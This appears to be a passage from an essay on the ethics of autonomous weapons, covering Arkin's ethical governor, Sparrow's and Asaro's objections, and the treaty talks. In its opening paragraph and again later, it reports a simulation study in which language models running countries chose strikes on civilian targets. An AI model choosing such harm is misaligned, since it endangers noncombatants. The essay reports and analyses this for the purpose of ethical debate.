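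Recommending a plan once is also easier than fighting a war. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) put three older models in charge of countries in 90 simulated crises lasting many turns. All three chose some civilian targets. Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.90. The models had not been adapted for military use, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how specialised systems would behave. Still, the gap between the models suggests that the software an army chooses could matter as much as the rules it sets.

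### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second objection would apply even to a machine that scored perfectly on any such test. Just war theory traditionally requires a state going to war to have the right intention as well as a just cause. They extend the requirement of right intention to individual soldiers, who should kill only for the reasons that justify the killing. They argue that a machine has no beliefs or attitudes and so cannot act for any reason. This conflicts with Sparrow's 2007 paper, in which the aircraft has its own reasons for bombing the prisoners.

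Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's main example is a sociopathic soldier, which Dombrovszki (2021) quotes at length in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The man does not enjoy hurting people, but he doesn't see their suffering as a reason to refrain. His country is fighting a just war of self-defence, and he joins up, perhaps because he loves following orders. He kills many enemy soldiers and always respects distinction and proportionality, though never for moral reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser conclude that if it is troubling to send this man to war, it is also troubling to send an autonomous weapon. They also discuss a racist soldier, but the sociopath is more like the machine because both lack moral reasons for killing, while the racist has bad ones.

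The example of the sociopathic soldier does produce unease, but some of it may come from doubt that he would follow the rules when nobody was watching. In the example he would, though the doubt is hard to set aside. If we were sure of him, and the only available replacement was an ordinary soldier who would kill more civilians, the civilians would have good reason to prefer the sociopath.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser wanted an objection that would count against autonomous weapons without also condemning driverless cars, which most people welcome. Dombrovszki doubts that they found one. A driverless car may also have to choose who lives, for instance in an unavoidable crash, and it doesn't choose for moral reasons either. The objection still applies to cars, though with much less weight, because a car faces such a choice only by rare misfortune, while the weapon's purpose is to choose whom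 to attack.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser claim far less for this objection than for the one about codifiability. They think an autonomous weapon's inability to act for the right reasons is always a strong consideration against using it, but other considerations can outweigh it. They could therefore accept the use of Arkin's robots if the robots made far fewer mistakes than human soldiers. They even allow that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would, in that respect, be a moral improvement on an ordinary one. Purves and Jenkins later returned to the question with Skerker in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, which concedes that critics have struggled to explain why being killed by a machine should be morally worse than being killed by a person.

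### Fear, anger and mercy

Tonkens replied to Arkin in 2012. He sympathised with Arkin's motives and agreed that if armies use such robots, they should program them to behave ethically. But he thought it unclear whether robots could behave better than people. He also argued that human soldiers would still fight and commit crimes, particularly when automated warfare presented them with complicated new ethical problems. Even if robots did better than soldiers in some situations, this would not show that a war with robots was more ethical overall, or that robots were the best protection against human misconduct. The ethics course for troops in Iraq gives that last point some support, since it suggests that armies can improve their soldiers' conduct without replacing them.

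Virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses, suggests a different objection. Arkin counts a robot's freedom from fear and anger as an advantage, but a robot without those emotions has no pity either. Asaro notes that combatants are expected under the laws of war to exercise compassion as well as judgement. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic challenges the assumption that unemotional killing is more ethical, drawing on the philosopher Günther Anders and the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Both feared what would happen to conscience when organisations used people like parts of a machine.

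A soldier who finds an enemy bathing in a river may lawfully shoot him but can also choose not to. A robot under Arkin's governor would have no such choice. It would fire whenever it had an obligation to attack and no prohibition applied. Commanders could write some mercy into the rules of engagement, for instance by forbidding attacks on unarmed soldiers, but the robot would still spare lawful targets only in circumstances the commanders had thought of.

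It is hard to know how many people would die because of this. The Army's survey in Iraq linked anger to the mistreatment of noncombatants, but a soldier's decision not to take a lawful shot leaves little evidence. Removing anger does not guarantee restraint, however. In Drinkall's simulations, an average measure of expected civilian casualties from the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

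Arkin did give his robot a substitute for one moral emotion, guilt. He and his colleagues designed a component that compares the harm a strike caused with the harm the governor had predicted. If the strike did more harm to noncombatants than predicted, a number representing guilt goes up, and it can't fall during the mission. As the number passes preset thresholds, the robot loses the use of some of its weapons, and eventually of all of them.

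The guilt function is a sensible safety device because it restrains a robot whose predictions have proved wrong. But it does not answer the objection about mercy, because it responds only after the harm has happened, and killing an enemy soldier whom a human might have spared would not raise the robot's guilt value.

### Bounded morality

Arkin answers objections about character and moral agency with bounded morality, which means keeping to moral standards only within the narrow situations a system was designed for. A robot used this way would not need to understand the whole of ethics. A conscientious officer could make the difficult judgement beforehand by sending it only to places where simple signs reliably identify lawful targets.

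Sparrow accepts much of this. There are few civilians in submarine warfare, and warplanes, tanks and self-propelled artillery have distinctive shapes and radar and infrared signatures. He thinks robots confined to a set area might identify such targets more reliably than people, and he rejects the claim that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate. But he still expects robots to have trouble recognising when an enemy has surrendered or can no longer fight. A crew could perhaps switch on an agreed "surrender beacon", but a warship holed below the waterline, with every sailor working to keep it afloat, may look on radar just like one that is ready to fight.

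Sparrow and Arkin only partly agree on where autonomous weapons could be used ethically. Sparrow thinks using them against insurgents or infantry in cities is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. Arkin also excludes counterinsurgency, but his examples of narrow missions include clearing rooms and countering snipers. The robot has only one job in these missions, but the people it meets may include frightened residents, wounded fighters and men trying to surrender. Sparrow's examples are easier because of who is likely to be present, which is a better basis for drawing the boundary than how narrow the task is.

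Sparrow also rejects Arkin's standard of comparison. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, which supports Arkin, requires only that robots perform better than the average human soldier. Sparrow replies that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't justify those deaths by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. He argues that Arkin's comparison works only if the number of civilian deaths is all that matters.

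Sparrow is right that the soldier has no excuse, but Arkin is comparing two forces that an army might send, and civilians have an interest in which one it sends. The comparison does not have to rest on total deaths, since Simpson and Müller compare the risks that individual noncombatants face.

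## Whether a machine may be given the decision to kill

If Arkin's robots made fewer unlawful attacks than soldiers would in the same places, as he hopes, complaints about poor target recognition or badly applied rules would lose most of their force. Asaro and Sparrow would still object, because they think a good safety record can't fulfill everything we owe to the people a robot might kill.

### The human record or full compliance

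Arkin judges robots against how soldiers actually behave. He calls the status quo on civilian deaths "utterly and wholly unacceptable" and thinks robots could credibly do better because soldiers have set such a low standard. Sparrow suggests that the standard for protecting noncombatants from deliberate or negligent attack should be perfection. He thinks it reasonable to expect this of soldiers, though they seldom achieve it, because they could always refrain from such attacks.

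Sparrow's figures of two and three civilians killed for every ten combatants count only deliberate or negligent killings. They leave out bystanders who die in a lawful, proportionate strike, so every civilian death in the example is a wrong. Suppose an army plans an operation against ten combatants in a district with 100 civilians, where soldiers would wrongly kill three civilians and robots would wrongly kill two. By Arkin's standard the army should send the robots, but by Sparrow's both forces fail, because the two people the robots kill are still wronged even though a third survives. Sparrow therefore calls Arkin's standard consequentialist, meaning that it judges by outcomes alone.

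But a commander can expect violations from soldiers as well as from robots. If it is wrong to send any force that will predictably commit violations, it is wrong to send soldiers too. Sparrow can reply that we may demand full compliance from soldiers, whereas it makes no sense to demand anything of a machine. Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), think this difference matters only if it creates a responsibility gap. They add that the difference may even favour robots, since some philosophers believe that societies exploit soldiers by making them carry the moral burden of killing.

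Arkin could also adopt Simpson and Müller's focus on individual risk. If nobody can tell beforehand which civilians will die, each of the 100 faces a 3% risk from the soldiers and a 2% risk from the robots, so each has a reason of their own to prefer the robots. Sparrow's charge still applies if the robots move the danger from some people to others, for instance by sparing children whom frightened soldiers would have shot but mistaking farmers' tools for rifles. Arkin therefore needs to claim that the robots would reduce the risk to each group of civilians as well as the number of dead, which is a stronger claim than he usually makes.

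Sparrow considers whether the civilians' own preferences could justify using robots. Brian Williams, who has written a book on the CIA's drone campaign, argues that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Sparrow answers that such consent is in effect coerced, because the armed forces are offering people a choice between two dangers that they need not have faced. He is right that this preference can't justify an attack, but it is still a good reason to use the method that the people at risk would choose if the attack is going to happen anyway.

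### Asaro's argument against delegation

Asaro separates two questions that comparisons of robots and soldiers tend to run together. One is whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions acceptably well, and the other is whether it ought to make them at all. His answer to the second question can be set out as follows:

1. Killing someone is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary, so somebody must determine that force is justified in the particular case.
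2. A commander may hand the authority to make that determination only to another responsible human being, and must then oversee that person.
3. An autonomous weapon is not a responsible human being.
4. Law and due process depend on human deliberation, so a machine's finding can't replace a person's, however accurate it is.
5. So each use of lethal force requires an informed and considered human decision.

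For premise 2, Asaro points to the military chain of command. Authority passes from the commander-in-chief down to the private, and at each level a human holds both the authority to use force and the responsibility for using it. For premise 4, he turns to the courts. He understands due process as the right to question a rule, and whether it fits the circumstances, before people who can understand the objection. A computer that replaced judges and juries would take away this right even if it made fewer mistakes than they do. Asaro would also apply the principle to policing, border control and the guarding of prisoners.

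Arkin might say that his robots already satisfy premise 2. In his UNODA chapter, he writes that a human is still in the loop "at the highest level", because a commander must give the robot its mission, just as a commander gives a soldier one. But a soldier with a mission still has to look at the people in front of him and decide whether to attack, and the commander may delegate that decision to him. The operator of Arkin's robot accepts an obligation to attack enemy convoys before anyone knows which convoy the robot will find or who will be parked beside it. The operator has therefore approved a kind of attack, but Asaro requires a decision about the particular lives at stake.

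Asaro argues that the person who approves an attack must have enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable for the result. These conditions would rule out some arrangements that armies might describe as human control. He imagines a poorly trained operator watching a list of targets stream down a screen and pressing a button to authorise each attack. Such an operator may be no better than an automaton, and Asaro considers it irresponsible to design a system that puts people in that position.

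### What the requirement would cost

If a machine could tell civilians from combatants better than any soldier, or find the least harmful way to destroy a target, Asaro would have it advise the person who decides. Arkin also welcomes systems that give soldiers ethical advice, but as an addition to his robots rather than a replacement.

If a robot may attack only when both the ethical governor and a human approve, the human can stop attacks that the governor would have allowed but can't add any. So there should be no more unlawful attacks than if the robot acted alone, unless engineers become careless because they know that someone will check. This weakens the objection, from those who expect robots to outperform people, that requiring human approval kills civilians by leaving the final decision with the less reliable party.

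An army that follows Asaro must hold back its robots when human approval is impossible, either because the enemy has jammed the communication link or because the battle is moving too fast for anyone to deliberate. It may then send soldiers instead, who in the district with 100 civilians would wrongly kill three people rather than two. Holding back could also be dangerous if the target was about to fire on a city.

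Asaro answers that in 2012 no machine could outperform people at these judgements. Remotely operated weapons already take soldiers out of immediate danger, which relieves some of the fear and stress behind their mistakes, although abuses by drone crews show the limits of this. He also warns against thinking any end is desirable enough to justify any means. But he insists on human review even for a machine that is "measurably better than human performance", so he has to accept that his principle could sometimes lead to deaths that the machine would have prevented. An argument based on the machines' unreliability would avoid this consequence, but it would fail once they became reliable.

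The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman doubt that there is much argument behind the objection to taking humans out of the decision. They say it "stops with a moral principle that one either accepts or does not". Asaro replies that the principle is already implicit in the law, because the rules of war call on combatants to weigh the possible cost in lives and to use judgement and compassion, and only people can do these things. He adds that without human control no one can guarantee that a killing is not arbitrary.

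This reply doesn't fully answer the charge. The Geneva Conventions were written for human combatants because there were no others, and it doesn't follow that they were meant to exclude machines. A robot that consistently applied a published rule to good evidence would not be acting arbitrarily in the ordinary sense of the word. Calling its attacks arbitrary because no human approved them assumes the point in dispute.

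The comparison with courts is also strained. An army gives enemy soldiers no hearing, and may lawfully shell them in their sleep. Due process fits cases like the shopkeeper's better, where a man's status is in doubt and he might have an explanation, though he can give it only if somebody stops to question him. MacIntosh (2016) would hand much of the law's administration to robots, but accepts that they could take part in some elements of law and morality, discussed by Immanuel Kant, only if they could set their own ends and become emotionally invested in them. This is a different limit from Asaro's.

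Premise 2 is harder to dismiss. People commonly accept that some duties can't be handed to someone just because they would perform them well. A judge may not let a clerk pass sentence, even if the clerk's sentences would be fairer. But we usually explain such rules by what they protect, such as accountability or public trust. Asaro needs something that would still be at stake when a commander answers for the robot and the robot performs well. Sparrow suggests respect for the person the robot kills.

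### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow starts from Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay *War and Massacre*. Nagel held that whatever we do to another person intentionally, even in war, must be aimed at that person "as a subject". It should express an attitude to him and not merely to the situation, and he should be able to recognise himself as its object. Sparrow thinks the principle of distinction allows even killing to meet this requirement. An attacker who asks whether a man is a combatant acknowledges that the man might have had a right not to be attacked, and so treats him as someone with a moral status, even if the answer is that he may be killed.

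When a robot selects the target, this relationship seems to be missing. Sparrow writes that in a fundamental sense "there is no one who decides" whether the target should live or die. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, has pointed out, however, that a robot kills people in much the same ways as the weapons soldiers already use. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* agrees but argues that he has missed the point of the objection, which concerns what moral agents owe one another.

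Sparrow sees a difficulty in his own argument. To say that nobody decides is to treat the robot as the killer, but a robot that is not a moral agent may be only a tool with which an officer kills. In that case the relationship Nagel requires would be between the officer and the people who die. The officer doesn't know who they are, but neither does an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. It also isn't settled at launch which people the robot will attack, but the same is true of a mine, which kills whoever steps on it. Sparrow accepts that if respect is possible with these weapons, neither fact rules it out with robots.

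He thinks describing robots as tools is somewhat awkward for their advocates, because the more they praise a robot's ability to make complex decisions by itself, the harder it is to believe that it simply carries out its user's intention. But he needs a different argument for weapons with no agency of their own.

Sparrow bases one objection on what the use of a robot expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it shows contempt for his humanity. Which acts count as mutilation depends partly on convention and can change, but the duty to respect the dead is more fundamental. Sparrow believes that most people already think sending a robot to kill someone shows similar contempt. The robot is the means of killing that we should judge, even if it fires the same Hellfire missile that a helicopter pilot might have fired, because the officer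 launches the robot, not the missile.

The evidence about what most people think is limited. Sparrow relies on a survey of Americans that the political scientist Charli Carpenter published in 2013. In it, 39% strongly opposed weapons that choose targets and fire without a human in the loop, and another 16% somewhat opposed them, but respondents weren't asked why and might have been worried about malfunctions. In a 2021 survey for Human Rights Watch, which did cover reasons, about 61% of respondents were opposed, and two-thirds of these agreed that such weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. That is roughly 40% of everyone questioned, a large minority but not enough to show a settled convention.

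Sparrow admits that his case against autonomous weapons is "(much) weaker" than critics might like because it relies on convention. If armies start using the robots and the public gets used to them, as it did to artillery and submarines, his argument will eventually lapse, though he suspects that outrage is more likely to grow. Because familiarity could remove his objection, it differs from Asaro's claim that no machine may ever have the authority to decide to kill.

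### The comparison with accepted weapons

Jenkins and Purves argue that the difference between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones is "illusory". They say that if a cruise missile is compatible with respect for the enemy, so is a robot. They grant that public aversion to a technology counts against it, but reply that many things can sway public opinion and only some of them concern what is right. They also argue that if sending soldiers would be permissible, sending robots that would kill fewer civilians is consistent with an ordinary understanding of respect.

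How well the comparison works depends on the robot. In a 2016 interview with the journal Ethics & International Affairs, Sparrow noted that cruise missiles already have a limited ability to select targets from a list. Arkin's robot, which is restricted to the kinds of target its commander has specified, is fairly close to such a missile, but a machine that decided for itself who deserved attack would be much less similar. The comparison can also raise objections to the older weapons. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines, and Sparrow observes that thinking about robots might make people more uneasy about anonymous killing in general. Skerker and colleagues also ask whether the moral concerns about autonomous weapons are distinct from those about long-distance weapons that humans guide.

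The point about civilians answers Sparrow less directly, because he is mainly concerned with respect for the enemy, and saving a bystander doesn't show respect for the soldier whom the robot kills. But the soldier will probably die whichever force the army sends, and the robot deprives him of a kind of recognition he may never know about, while the civilian could lose her life. If respect for persons matters to us, it is odd to give his loss of recognition priority over her loss of life.

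Sparrow's reply, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), defends the idea that some weapons are *mala in se*, or evil in themselves. He rejects two common explanations of this idea. Some philosophers say that such weapons can't be used with distinction and proportionality, but an army could lay mines in a marked and fenced area where no civilian would go. The category would also be redundant if those two principles fully explained it. Others point to the suffering that the weapons cause, but accepted weapons cause terrible suffering too. He adds that anyone who would use a weapon whenever it brought about a good result doesn't really believe in the category.

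Sparrow then concedes that only the strictest opponents of consequentialism would refuse to use such a weapon no matter how many lives were at stake, so he claims more carefully that using an evil weapon is a moral tragedy even if it saves lives. Once he allows that a tragedy can be the right choice, his disagreement with Arkin is partly about how many civilians a robot would have to save. He then has to weigh his objection, which is based on what we owe each person, against the number of casualties.

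### A moratorium or a ban

Asaro and Sparrow both want a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons. Asaro's version would restrict how people decide to use force, whatever the weapon, and negotiators could exempt borderline cases such as missile defences. He rejects the claim that the technology is inevitable. He points out that bans on landmines and cluster munitions haven't eliminated these weapons, but have made them harder to sell at a profit and to use without repercussions.

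Arkin prefers a moratorium, at least until governments agree on what they are regulating and researchers find out whether the robots can deliver humanitarian benefits. He argues that a ban before then would give up a chance to reduce the atrocities and mistakes that soldiers commit, as he had in a 2013 article excerpted in IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*. If the robots prove able to deliver those benefits, he would introduce them gradually, in well-defined circumstances, with a means for humans to override them while they operate. An override is less than Asaro demands, because the attack goes ahead unless somebody intervenes.

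Arkin says he is "not averse to a ban" if it proves impossible to reduce noncombatant casualties with these weapons, but it is hard to see what would persuade him of that. He writes that if researchers collectively declared that machines could never outdo soldiers even on narrow missions, he would take them to mean that artificial intelligence in general is unattainable. He could treat any lesser failure as a reason to keep trying. His condition also concerns only performance, so it does not address the objections of Asaro and Sparrow, which apply even to a robot that does reduce casualties. For now, the two sides are closer than the words "moratorium" and "ban" suggest, since either policy would keep the robots off the battlefield.

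Governments have adopted neither. O'Connell recounts in *Banning Autonomous Killing* that in April 2013 the UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns called for a moratorium on taking fully autonomous weapons beyond the design stage until a panel of experts could propose an international policy. Talks followed in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* reports that campaigners there first sought a total ban, then a ban on offensive weapons only, and later a requirement of meaningful human control. By November 2026 the talks had produced no treaty after more than a decade, and governments had not settled whether any rules should be legally binding. The United States has preferred nonbinding measures, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.
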